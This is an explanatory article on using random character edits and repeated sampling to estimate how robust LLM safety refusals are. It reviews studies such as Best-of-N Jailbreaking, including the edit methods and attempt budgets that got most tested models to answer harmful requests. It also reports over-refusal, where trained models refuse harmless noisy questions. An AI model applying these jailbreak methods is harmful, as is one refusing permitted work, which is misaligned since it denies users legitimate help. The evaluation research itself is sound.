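# Random augmentation of test inputs as a way to estimate how robust LLM safety behaviour is

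## What a random augmentation test is and what it estimates

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Before release, its developer usually adds safety training, which uses example conversations and preferences between replies to teach the model to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Random augmentation is a way to measure how dependable these refusals are. A tester makes many randomly altered copies of each harmful request in a set (with a few characters swapped, added or dropped), sends the copies to the model and counts how often it fails to refuse.

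*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes safety training as raising the odds of safe replies relative to unsafe ones, which makes unsafe replies rare but still possible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, lists trained refusals as one layer of protection alongside system-level classifiers and offline misuse detection. A tester can therefore test either the model alone or the full product, and should expect different results from the two.

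### Why one reply to one wording is a thin test

Developers commonly report refusals as a share of requests. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the share of single harmful messages, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, for which the reply did not facilitate the harm. This share was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on the claude.ai site, where Anthropic's standing instructions precede the conversation. Such figures measure how often the model failed, but not how close it came to failing on the other requests.

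Models normally choose each word partly at random, with the amount of randomness controlled by a setting called temperature, so a second reply to the same message can differ from the first. A test that collects one reply per message misses this variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). Each reply was judged a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one of these verdicts. Some of the changes were only between refusal and partial compliance, and verdicts varied far more for requests about copyrighted text than for the rest, so these percentages aren't rates of serious failure. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, the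 verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from the full set of replies only 92.5% of the time.

A single reply also gives very coarse data, because the observed failure rate of a request after one reply can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. If the true rate is 3%, one reply will look clean 97% of the time, and ten replies will all look clean about 74% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes the general point that a request with no failures in a few samples may still have a nonzero chance of failing. Even a small chance matters when a model receives many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that a model that receives billions of queries a day will produce even its rare bad outputs, and criticises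 current safety tests for mapping which inputs cause harm while ignoring the randomness of the outputs.

The other missing part is variation in the wording. People mistype, and they format the same message in different ways. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why a model's response to the clean wording may be a poor guide to its responses to slightly altered versions. The network is nonlinear, so its average internal response over many altered prompts need not match its response to the original, and can fall on the other side of a decision threshold. The paper's experiments cover classification tasks, not refusals, and in some tasks the altered prompts gave better results than the clean ones, so the theory alone doesn't predict whether alterations will help or hurt. For refusals, the evidence is experimental.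 *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that random edits raised the failure rates of most models tested.

### The procedure

Vega and colleagues define the test formally, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially the same pipeline, which has five steps.

1. Choose the requests. The tester treats them as a sample from some wider population of harmful messages; Vega and colleagues used 450, spread evenly over 45 classes of harm. The choice deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. When Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read the ten "political activities" requests in one published set, they found that answering would clearly break the policy in question in one case. Seven were borderline, and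 two were not violations at all. A model that answers those two has not failed.

2. Fix a distribution of augmentations and draw from it. To take a harmless sentence, "Explain how a vaccine works" might become "Explain hw a vaccZine works". Vega and colleagues either inserted one string of random characters (at the start, at the end or somewhere inside) or changed, added or deleted single characters at scattered positions, choosing characters and positions uniformly at random. They scaled the amount of change to the length of the request, since a fixed number of edits could garble a short message and hardly touch a long one. No draw depends on how the model answered earlier ones.

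3. Collect the replies, one fresh reply for each augmented request, and record the model version, the temperature and any standing instructions. In their main experiments Vega and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. That way the differences between attempts came from the edits.

4. Judge each reply against the original request. The judge, a person or a classifier, does not score the reply against the altered text. If an edit happens to turn the request into a different question and the model answers that question, the reply gives no help with the original harm and should not count as a failure.

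5. Aggregate the verdicts. By now the tester has a grid with a row for each request and a column for each attempt, filled with zeros and ones, and there is more than one defensible way of boiling it down to a number.

### Three failure rates

Take a single request and let p be the chance that one random attempt at it fails, where the attempt includes both the draw of the augmentation and the draw of the reply. That is the per-request failure rate. The tester estimates it by the share of ones in the row. Its average over all requests is the per-attempt failure rate; for R requests with rates p₁ to p_R,

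per-attempt failure rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_R) / R.

The N-attempt failure rate is the share of requests for which the model fails on at least one of N attempts. Papers write it ASR@N, for attack success rate. The name is easy to misread. Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, both point out that the rate is a fraction of requests, not of attacks or replies.

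For one request the formula follows from elementary probability. One attempt passes with probability 1 − p. Each attempt draws a new augmentation and a new reply, so for a given request the attempts are independent, and all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Nguyen and colleagues give the case of p = 1%, where the chance of at least one failure rises from 1% with a single attempt to about 60% with 90, although nothing about the model has changed. For a whole set of requests the expected N-attempt rate is the average of this expression:

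N-attempt failure rate = (1/R) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N], with the sum running over the R requests.

The formula has to be applied to each request before averaging, because applying it to the average p gives a different answer, sometimes a very different one. Suppose that 100 requests each fail 3% of the time. After 50 attempts at each, the expected share with at least one failure is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. If instead three requests always fail and the other 97 never do, the average per-attempt rate is still 3%, but the share after 50 attempts is only 3%. The table adds an intermediate case and three other budgets.

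| Failure rates of the 100 requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3% | 3% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 50 at 6%, 50 at 0% | 3% | 23% | 48% | 50% |
| 3 at 100%, 97 at 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes possible for a given average p. For N above 1, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^N rises less steeply as p grows, so the N-attempt rate is highest when every request has the same p and lowest when each request either always fails or never does. If we know only that a model fails 3% of attempts, its 50-attempt rate could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 78%.

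Real models differ in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings, using two Llama 2 chat models (released in 2023 and since replaced). The single-reply failure rate stayed near 20% across the settings, apart from those with the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 rose as the sampling became more random. This happened because failures were spread across more requests. Many requests became less likely to fail, but fewer had almost no chance of failing, and a small chance per reply adds up over 49 replies. Feng and colleagues report a related reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random augmentation had a lower failure rate than a rival method at one attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts.

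Which summary is appropriate depends on the question. The per-attempt rate measures how often a single attempt of this kind goes wrong. The N-attempt rate measures how often someone who tries N times succeeds at least once, which fits the persistent person Vega and colleagues have in mind. The tester chooses N, so it is not a property of the model. Both summaries can be calculated from the row-by-row rates, which also show how much the rate varies between rows.

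Vega and colleagues used a variant of the N-attempt rate, because a classifier that judges 25 replies has 25 chances to raise a false alarm. They counted a request as broken only when the share of failing attempts exceeded a threshold, which they set separately for each type of augmentation using human labels. Their measure is the same as the N-attempt rate when the threshold is zero, but with a higher threshold it is a different quantity and need not rise with N. For example, a request that fails on 3% of attempts will almost always end up below a 10% threshold, given enough attempts.

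### Where the randomness comes from

If a tester reran the whole test, the result would change because the requests, augmentations and replies would differ, and because the judge can make errors in both directions. These sources of variation need different remedies. More attempts per request average out random variation in the augmentations and replies, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative set of requests or a judge that is biased in one direction.

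Feng and colleagues fold the augmentation, the reply and the verdict into a single random trial per attempt, on the ground that all three can vary when someone repeats them. That is convenient and, for the formulas above, harmless. Biroli separates augmentations from replies, which becomes necessary as soon as a tester collects several replies to the same augmented text. Let p now depend on both the request and the augmentation. With N augmentations and M replies to each, the share of requests with at least one failure is the average over requests of

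1 − [average over augmentations of (1 − p)^M]^N.

For M = 1, the inner average is one minus the per-request failure rate, which gives the earlier formula. For larger M, the result also depends on how failures are distributed among the augmentations. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, but applied to the augmentations of a single request. Suppose 3% of a request's augmentations always draw an unsafe reply and the rest never do. Fifty attempts, each with a new augmentation, have a 78% chance of producing at least one failure. If all fifty replies are to the same augmentation, the chance is only 3%, because the augmentation is drawn once.

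Replies still vary a little at temperature zero, although that setting should in principle remove their randomness. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which applied random augmentation with much larger budgets, attributes some variation at temperature zero to floating-point noise (small rounding differences in computer arithmetic) and describes its effect as minor compared with that of the augmentations. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests still changed verdict across seeds at temperature zero, and traced at least some of those changes to the judge rather than the model.

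### Average case and worst case

All three rates are averages over random changes, or derive from such averages. Much of the research on robustness has aimed at a stricter property, adversarial robustness, which requires that a model's prediction stay the same under every change within some budget. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) contrasts this, for classifiers, with probabilistic robustness, the probability that the prediction stays the same under a random change. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) had already used probabilistic robustness as a training target. It proposed to protect a classifier against most perturbations instead of all of them, on the premise that a few rare events account for a disproportionate part of the drawbacks of worst-case training. For language models, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*,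 likewise distinguishes vulnerability to a family of attacks from the stability of the output under small changes to the input.

The failure rate under random augmentation and the worst-case result can differ greatly. For a 100-character request, there are 9,400 ways to replace one character with another printable one (100 positions times 94 alternatives). If the model replies deterministically and exactly one of these variants produces an unsafe reply, the per-request failure rate is about 0.01%, and 50 random attempts have roughly a 0.5% chance of finding that variant. By the worst-case standard, the model fails on this request. Trying every variant would be certain to find the failure, but replacing two characters already gives almost 44 million variants. Attackers therefore use directed search, in which they choose each change based on the model's replies or its internal gradients.

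The formulas also don't apply to directed search. They require every attempt to be an independent draw from one distribution, whereas a directed search uses the results of failed attempts to choose later ones. Biroli therefore leaves iterative attacks out of his model. A failed search also doesn't prove that no failing input exists nearby. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes three claims: that no failing input exists near the original, that a particular attack found none, and that the share of failing inputs nearby is below some cap. A random augmentation test addresses the third claim, and can support it only at a stated level of confidence because the sample is finite.

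Raising N moves the result from the average towards the worst case. As N grows, the N-attempt rate climbs towards the share of requests whose failure rate is above zero. If replies are deterministic, this limit is the worst case over the augmentations the tester's distribution can produce. At ordinary temperatures this limit is much less informative, because random sampling gives a vast range of possible replies some tiny probability, so nearly every request would fail eventually. In the example of the 9,400 variants, a tester drawing at random would need about 6,500 attempts for an even chance of finding the one that fails.

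## Experiments with a few random edits per request

Twenty-five random edits to a request are enough to show whether a model refuses it consistently, but far too few to find a rare failing variant. In November 2024 Vega and colleagues published the first systematic study of whether models still refuse after such edits. Earlier research on random misspellings had mostly measured how they hurt translation systems and text classifiers. For chatbots, researchers had used random edits mainly as a defence, because many carefully built attack messages stop working once a few characters change. Vega and colleagues studied the reverse case, where a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request but might answer a slightly altered copy.

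### The 25-augmentation experiment

The experiments covered 17 open-weight models, including three versions with extra training against attacks, and a smaller experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model received 25 augmentations of each of the 450 requests, which came from the public dataset SORRY-Bench. The models ran with greedy decoding and no system prompt. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the results don't describe current models.

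Three of the six types of augmentation inserted a string at the start of the request, at the end or at a random position. The other three replaced, added or deleted characters scattered through the request. The number of characters inserted or edited was 5% of the request's length, rounded down, so a 200-character request received a 10-character string or 10 scattered edits. A request of fewer than 20 characters would not have changed.

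The table gives the main results. A gain is the failure rate after 25 augmented attempts minus the failure rate of the unaltered request, in percentage points, averaged over the three types in the group.

| Model | Failure rate, unaltered request | Gain from inserted strings | Gain from character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +1.8 | +12.1 |
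| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.8 | +20.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +9.8 | +19.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +10.0 | +18.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +17.6 | +20.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | +8.3 | +10.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | +3.4 | +6.1 |

The five Llama, Phi and Qwen models had explicit safety training, and the most effective of the six edit types raised their failure rates by about 11 to 21 percentage points. Those figures use the paper's thresholds. If any single flagged reply counted as a failure, the range would be 19 to 39 points. Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr had no such training and refused less often to begin with, but random edits still made them fail more often.

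Character edits produced larger gains than inserted strings on every model in the table. Vega and colleagues suggest that this is because models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A random string at the end of a request leaves the tokens before it almost unchanged, whereas a wrong letter inside a word can break one familiar token into several odd ones. The meaning is still easy to guess, but the token sequence may be unlike anything in the safety training. They did not test this explanation directly, but a side experiment is consistent with it. At up to twice the original strength, character edits tended to produce larger gains than before, while the gains from inserted strings stayed much the same.

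GPT-4o's failure rate on unaltered requests is 34.9%, higher than that of any Llama model in the table. However, SORRY-Bench includes categories such as medical, legal and financial advice, and replies are scored only on whether they comply, so many of these "failures" would strike few people as dangerous. The failure rates are therefore weaker evidence about harm than the gains are about how steady the refusals are.

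A standing instruction to be safe lowered most models' failure rates on unaltered requests, but much of their sensitivity to random edits remained. Llama 3 8B's failure rate on unaltered requests fell from 23.6% to 9.1%, and character edits still added 8.7 percentage points. Phi 3 Small's rate on unaltered requests rose from 16.7% to 20.0%.

### One try against 25

In this comparison, the unaltered request had one attempt and the augmented request had 25. That is defensible with greedy decoding, because repeating an unaltered request should produce the same reply each time. But the gain may have arisen either because edits make safety behaviour more likely to fail on a typical attempt, or only because 25 different inputs offer more chances for it to fail.

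The second explanation can account for large gains by itself. Suppose a model fails on 15 of 100 unaltered requests. Under random edits, 13 requests always fail, 20 fail on one attempt in ten and 67 never fail. The average failure rate per attempt is still 15%, but after 25 attempts per request, the expected share of requests with at least one failure is 32%, a gain of 17 points.

Something similar happened with Zephyr in a separate experiment, where Vega and colleagues added random suffixes of 5 to 50 characters. The model's safety behaviour failed in 82% to 83% of individual attempts, slightly below the 85.6% for unaltered requests, but 94% to 96% of requests produced at least one failure in 25 attempts. The suffixes therefore made the average attempt slightly safer, and the higher failure rate per request came entirely from counting more attempts. Zephyr had no safety training and suffixes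 are the milder kind of augmentation, so this result may not hold for character edits on a Llama model. At ordinary temperatures, where the unaltered request also got 25 different replies, the advantage of random edits shrank on every model and often reversed.

A later experiment with rewordings included the missing control. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature zero. They sent each request in its original wording, as a machine-made paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of Chinese and English, and as an indirect question. Comparing each rewording with the original on each model gave 20 comparisons. Only six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording lowered the failure rate. Even so,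 between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the original wording but failed in at least one of the others.

For two of the models, they also sent the original wording five times. None of the 370 requests produced a new failure, although the text of the replies often changed. At temperature zero, repeating a request without rewording it therefore added almost nothing, and the new failures came from the rewording. No single rewording was consistently more dangerous. The total rose because different requests failed under different wordings.

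I would read the gain of 11 to 21 points in the same way, but settling the question requires the per-attempt rates for character edits. The gain measures how much random edits help a persistent user of a deterministic model. To tell whether the edits weaken the average refusal, a tester has to compare the per-attempt rate with the rate for unaltered requests.

### Model size and weight compression

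Vega and colleagues also compared larger models with smaller ones from the same family, and quantized models with their originals. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. They concluded that larger models tend to be safer and heavily quantized ones less safe, with exceptions in both cases.

These comparisons use the models' augmented failure rates, so they mix sensitivity to edits with a difference that existed before any edit. Comparing the unaltered rates as well separates the two. In the table, a positive number means the first model in the row failed more often, and the augmented figures are averages over all six types of edit.

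| Comparison | Difference on unaltered requests | Difference on augmented requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B against 7B | −9.3 | −9.4 |
| Phi 3 Medium against Mini | +8.9 | +9.9 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B against 0.5B | −13.8 | −23.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B against 0.5B | −1.3 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4-bit against original | +1.1 | +10.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, 4-bit against original | −0.2 | +7.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit against original | +7.6 | +8.3 |
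| Qwen 2 7B, 4-bit against original | −25.1 | −13 |

On unaltered requests, the larger Vicuna model was safer than the smaller one, while the larger Phi model was less safe. Random edits hardly changed either gap. Qwen was the only family in which the larger models seemed more robust to the edits themselves.

Compressing Llama 3 8B to 4 bits raised the failure rate by 1.1 points on unaltered requests, 10.5 points on augmented requests, and 14.9 points on requests with character edits alone. A developer who tested the compressed model only on unaltered requests would have missed most of this increase. Milder 8-bit compression changed most rates very little. *Aligned but Fragile* (May 2026) also reports higher failure rates for the same Llama model after compression, with worse results under harsher compression, and after adding random noise to the network's weights or internal signals.

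Compressed Qwen 2 7B, by contrast, appears much safer, but Vega and colleagues inspected its replies and found that they had become worse in general. A model that can no longer write useful answers will not write harmful ones either, and a safety test that uses only harmful requests does not separate this loss of ability from good judgement.

### Why harmless requests need the same edits

The same problem is worse in a model trained to resist attacks. One of the 17 models was a version of Zephyr built with adversarial training, in which its developers generated attack messages during training and taught the model to refuse them. The attacks were 20-token suffixes that look like gibberish. Vega and colleagues tested this version with random suffixes of various lengths. They also sent it 80 harmless questions from the MT-Bench benchmark with the same kind of suffix.

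| Length of random suffix | Harmful requests with a failure in 25 attempts, ordinary Zephyr | The same, adversarially trained | Harmless attempts answered, ordinary Zephyr | The same, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 94% | 71% | 91% | 82% |
| 25 characters | 94% | 26% | 85% | 45% |
| 50 characters | 95% | 20% | 84% | 41% |

The harmful columns show that the defence works well against long suffixes and weakly against short ones. The harmless columns show that the trained model also refused or failed to answer more than half of ordinary questions once the suffix reached 25 characters. Many of these replies repeated the refusal sentence from its training word for word. The model still answered far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so it had learned to distinguish them to some extent, but it had also learned to refuse gibberish.

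A model that refuses every message containing a typo would have a failure rate of zero in a random augmentation test but would be unusable. To detect this kind of over-refusal, evaluators can apply the same distribution of edits to harmless requests and report how many the model answers before and after.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) shows that a model can refuse most harmful prompts and still wrongly refuse many harmless ones. It tested five models on harmful and harmless prompts in several written forms of Arabic, including Arabizi, which uses the Latin alphabet. Two Qwen models and Fanar refused only 23% to 44% of the harmful Arabizi prompts. Llama 3 8B and ALLaM refused 84% and 70%, which makes them look robust, but they also handled the script badly, refusing 50% and 45% of the harmless Arabizi prompts.

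Rewording may normally shift safety behaviour in both directions, making models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested 250 harmless prompts in their five wordings, and 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. That is at least as large as the 5% to 13% of harmful requests whose responses went from safe to unsafe, though the two sets of prompts were not matched item by item. Grammar has a similar effect. In *Mood Matters* (2026), commands and plain statements drew the highest refusal rates for both harmful requests (100% and 98%) and harmless ones (25% and 30%).

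The choice of harmless requests also matters. General knowledge questions are easy to recognise as harmless, so they mainly show whether a model refuses noisy text. Harmless requests with suspicious vocabulary are a harder control. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) uses about 10,000 of these, made by paraphrasing 2,000 originals five times each. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

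They also compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, using a score that combined differences in the model's token-level behaviour. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for a severe contradiction, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. These percentages depend on that threshold, and the check that a paraphrase kept its meaning was lenient, so I trust the contrast more than the exact figures. A tester can get a simpler version of this information by also keeping the row-by-row results for harmless requests.

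### Type and strength of edit

A failure rate under random augmentation depends on both the model and the distribution of edits. If the tester switches from suffixes to scattered edits, or from editing 5% of characters to editing 10%, the failure rate will usually change even though the model is the same.

If every request received the same number of random edits, a comparison between two sets of requests would partly reflect how long the requests are. Ten scattered edits touch a given eight-letter word about 57% of the time in a 100-character request, but about 8% of the time in a 1,000-character request. If 5% of the characters are edited instead, the chance is about 34% at either length.

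Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses a prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one carefully chosen word with a synonym that has no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an inert word in the same prompts changed refusals by at most 2 points. If misspellings have a similar effect, some random augmentations disturb an influential word and others miss it, which would help explain why a model answers one augmented copy and refuses the next. It would also mean that random edits, which show average behaviour, have very different effects from edits of the same size chosen to find the worst case.

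Even when the number of edits is a fixed percentage of a request's length, some requests lose their meaning sooner than others. A long request gets more edits in total, so there are more chances to spoil a name, a number or a negation.

### Whether the meaning survives

Vega and colleagues chose their 5% partly to keep short requests legible, but some random edits will still destroy the meaning.

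The resulting error is easy to estimate when the judge scores replies against the original request. Suppose a share m of augmentations destroys the meaning, and replies to those never help with the original harm. The measured per-attempt rate is then (1 − m) times the rate for valid augmentations. With m at 7%, a true rate of 4% would be measured as 3.7%. For light edits the error is small, and it makes the model look safer than it is. On harmless requests, garbling can instead raise the measured refusal rate, because a model that cannot understand a question may ask what it means, and a judge may count that as a refusal.

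Few studies have people check the altered texts. Zbib and colleagues had two annotators check 120 transformed Arabic prompts, 30 in each of four forms. Of the 30 "noisy" Arabic prompts, 22 were natural or mostly natural, 6 were understandable but unnatural, and 2 were invalid or had changed meaning. Arabizi had the same counts, while the Egyptian and Levantine dialect versions each had 27 that were natural or mostly natural. The annotators agreed on 85.8% of the prompts. The 7% above comes from the 2 in 30, but so small a sample is compatible with a true share from about 2% to 21%. Auditing a few hundred prompts would add little work to a typical test, which involves thousands of replies.

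Rewording a request carries a larger risk than adding typos, because it can change the task while the sentence still reads fluently. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), turning a request to do something into a question about whether it is acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88% across eight models, because the task had changed even though the topic was the same and the words were similar.

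This affects how to interpret Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, which otherwise looks like the closest successor to the 25-augmentation experiment. Heverin took 65 requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, reworded each one 25 times and coded the replies by hand. Only 4.4% of attempts on GPT-4o and 5.3% on GPT-4.1 produced full or partial compliance, but 28% and 32% of the requests, respectively, produced it at least once.

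Those shares would have been about 67% and 74% if every request had failed at the average rate, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. The kind of material requested mattered more than the style of rewording. Requests for ransom note text failed on 16% and 24% of attempts, and requests for malware code never failed.

Two features of Heverin's design push these figures up, however. He kept only requests that the model had refused at first, so the failure rate started at zero and could only rise. Some of his rewordings also asked for a higher-level or explicitly non-operational answer. A model that answers a milder question with a general description has not necessarily failed, yet the coding scheme could record partial compliance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues handled this better by having a judge rate whether each rewording kept the request's intent. Excluding the doubtful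 rewordings lowered the share of requests with any failure on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

Their results also show why a fall in refusals is not enough to establish a failure. Translation into Chinese lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 71% to 59%, but it also lowered the share of unsafe replies from 15% to 8%.

Heavier rewriting is less like random augmentation. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) recast harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles and found that leading models were consistently riskier on these than on the originals. This tests disguise, because the new wording is chosen to hide the intent. Vega and colleagues compared their edits with an automated attack that rewords a request after each refusal. The attack produced many more "successes", but it often watered the request down, and the replies were sometimes milder than what the original had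 asked for. Random typos have the advantage of leaving the request as harmful as it was.

### Human-like typos

Uniformly random edits are simple to define and repeat, but they don't closely resemble real typos. Vega and colleagues drew from all printable characters, so a bracket or a percent sign could land in the middle of a word. Most real typos come from hitting a neighbouring key, dropping a letter or swapping two.

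*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MULTYPO, a program that imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard for that language, swaps two letters only when different hands type them, edits longer words more often and never changes the first letter of a word. The paper compares it with a uniform method that uses the same four operations (replace, insert, delete and swap) but ignores keyboard layout.

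At least 15 participants per language judged 15 sentences from each method. In English, they rated an average of 10.0 MULTYPO sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 of the uniform ones. MULTYPO scored significantly higher in 11 of 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where MULTYPO averaged 6.0 and the uniform method 6.6, which was not a significant difference.

Models' scores also depended on the kind of typo. With typos in 40% of words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 42.7% of grade-school mathematics problems under MULTYPO and 26.0% under uniform typos. Part of that gap may come from numbers, which MULTYPO deliberately does not change. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were almost equal, at 49.3% and 48.8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training text contained similar ones.

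These results measure accuracy and may not apply to refusals. If models read realistic typos more easily than uniform edits, they may be more likely to recognise a harmful request and refuse it, but they may also understand it better and give a more useful answer. Uniform edits could therefore overstate or understate the failure rate that ordinary typing would produce.

The edit strengths are at least roughly comparable. When 5% of characters change, a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing an edit, which puts the 2024 experiment between MULTYPO's settings of 10% and 40% of words. A message with typos in 10% of its words looks hastily typed, but few people would send one with typos in 40% of its words without noticing.

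The right distribution of edits therefore depends on who the test is meant to represent. Keyboard-based typos at a low rate are a better model of ordinary users' accidental errors. If the test represents someone who damages a request on purpose and tries again, the edits don't need to look natural, so uniform edits are a reasonable choice as long as the request stays legible.

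## Experiments with thousands of attempts per request

A person who garbles a request on purpose can try far more than 25 times. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Hughes, Price and colleagues released in December 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measured how often models fail with a limit of 10,000 attempts per request. The models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the figures are out of date, but the design and the method of computing the results still matter to anyone planning such a test.

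### The 10,000-attempt experiment

The 159 requests were plainly worded and came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For each attempt, a program randomly scrambled letters inside words, changed the case of letters, and replaced a few characters with their neighbours in the standard character table. "Explain how a vaccine works" might become "eXlpAin hOW a VcacIne WoRks". These edits are much heavier than the 5% that Vega and colleagues used, but Hughes and colleagues checked that people could still read the results.

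The models replied at temperature 1, and GPT-4o judged each reply. Attempts on each request stopped at the first failure or after 10,000 attempts. The researchers also read every flagged reply and counted it as a failure if it gave any information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

The table shows N-attempt failure rates for N = 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The last column is the 100-attempt rate divided by the 10,000-attempt rate. The rates for 100 and 1,000 attempts are resampling estimates and are probably too high, for a reason explained below with the method.

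| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Share of failing requests found within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | 22% |

With a single attempt at each unaltered request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on one of 159 requests (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on none. After 10,000 augmented attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed on 124 requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Google's optional safety filter switched off, on 79. The two models' failure rates were therefore nearly the same after one attempt but differed by 28 percentage points after 10,000. Some of the increase comes from repetition alone, but repeating the unaltered requests up to 500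 times produced far fewer failures than augmented attempts did.

The last column is useful for choosing how many attempts to make per request. A request that fails on 0.01% of attempts has only a 1% chance of failing within 100 attempts, but a 63% chance within 10,000. The extra 9,900 attempts therefore mostly expose requests with failure rates well below 1%. Most of the requests that failed on the Gemini models were of this kind, so a 100-attempt test would have missed them.

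Defences lowered attack success rates by very different amounts. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 94%. A version with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text, reached 52%. Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, reached 5% after 6,000 attempts. That figure rose to 67% when the researchers also changed the system prompt, so the 5% is a poor guide to other set-ups. In the online discussion of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the researchers also reported a rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

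The method also works with images and audio. The researchers made up to 7,200 attempts per request, showing models pictures of the written requests in varying fonts, colours and positions, and playing them spoken requests with varying speed, pitch, volume and background noise. Failure rates ranged from 25% to 88% for images and from 59% to 87% for audio. With the same limit on attempts, GPT-4o failed on 56% of requests shown as images and 87% of those given as text.

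### Requests that are hard for every model

For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took to produce a failure, with those that never failed tied for last place. They compared the models' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs of models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Reruns of GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds scored 0.78 and 0.86, so one model's ranking predicted another's almost as well as it predicted a rerun of the same model. The circuit-breaking model's correlations with other models were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5.

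The numbers of attempts agreed less well between runs than the rankings did, and for a single request they often differed by several orders of magnitude. Chance alone explains much of this. If a request has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, one run in 20 will reach the first failure by attempt 5, and another one in 20 will have no failure in the first 298 attempts. The position of the first failure is therefore a rough measure of a single request's difficulty, even when the ranking of 159 requests is fairly stable.

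The same requests tend to be difficult for most models, so the choice of requests raises or lowers most models' failure rates together. If one model fails on 90% of one set and another fails on 50% of a different set, the gap may come entirely from the sets. A reliable comparison requires testing both models on the same requests.

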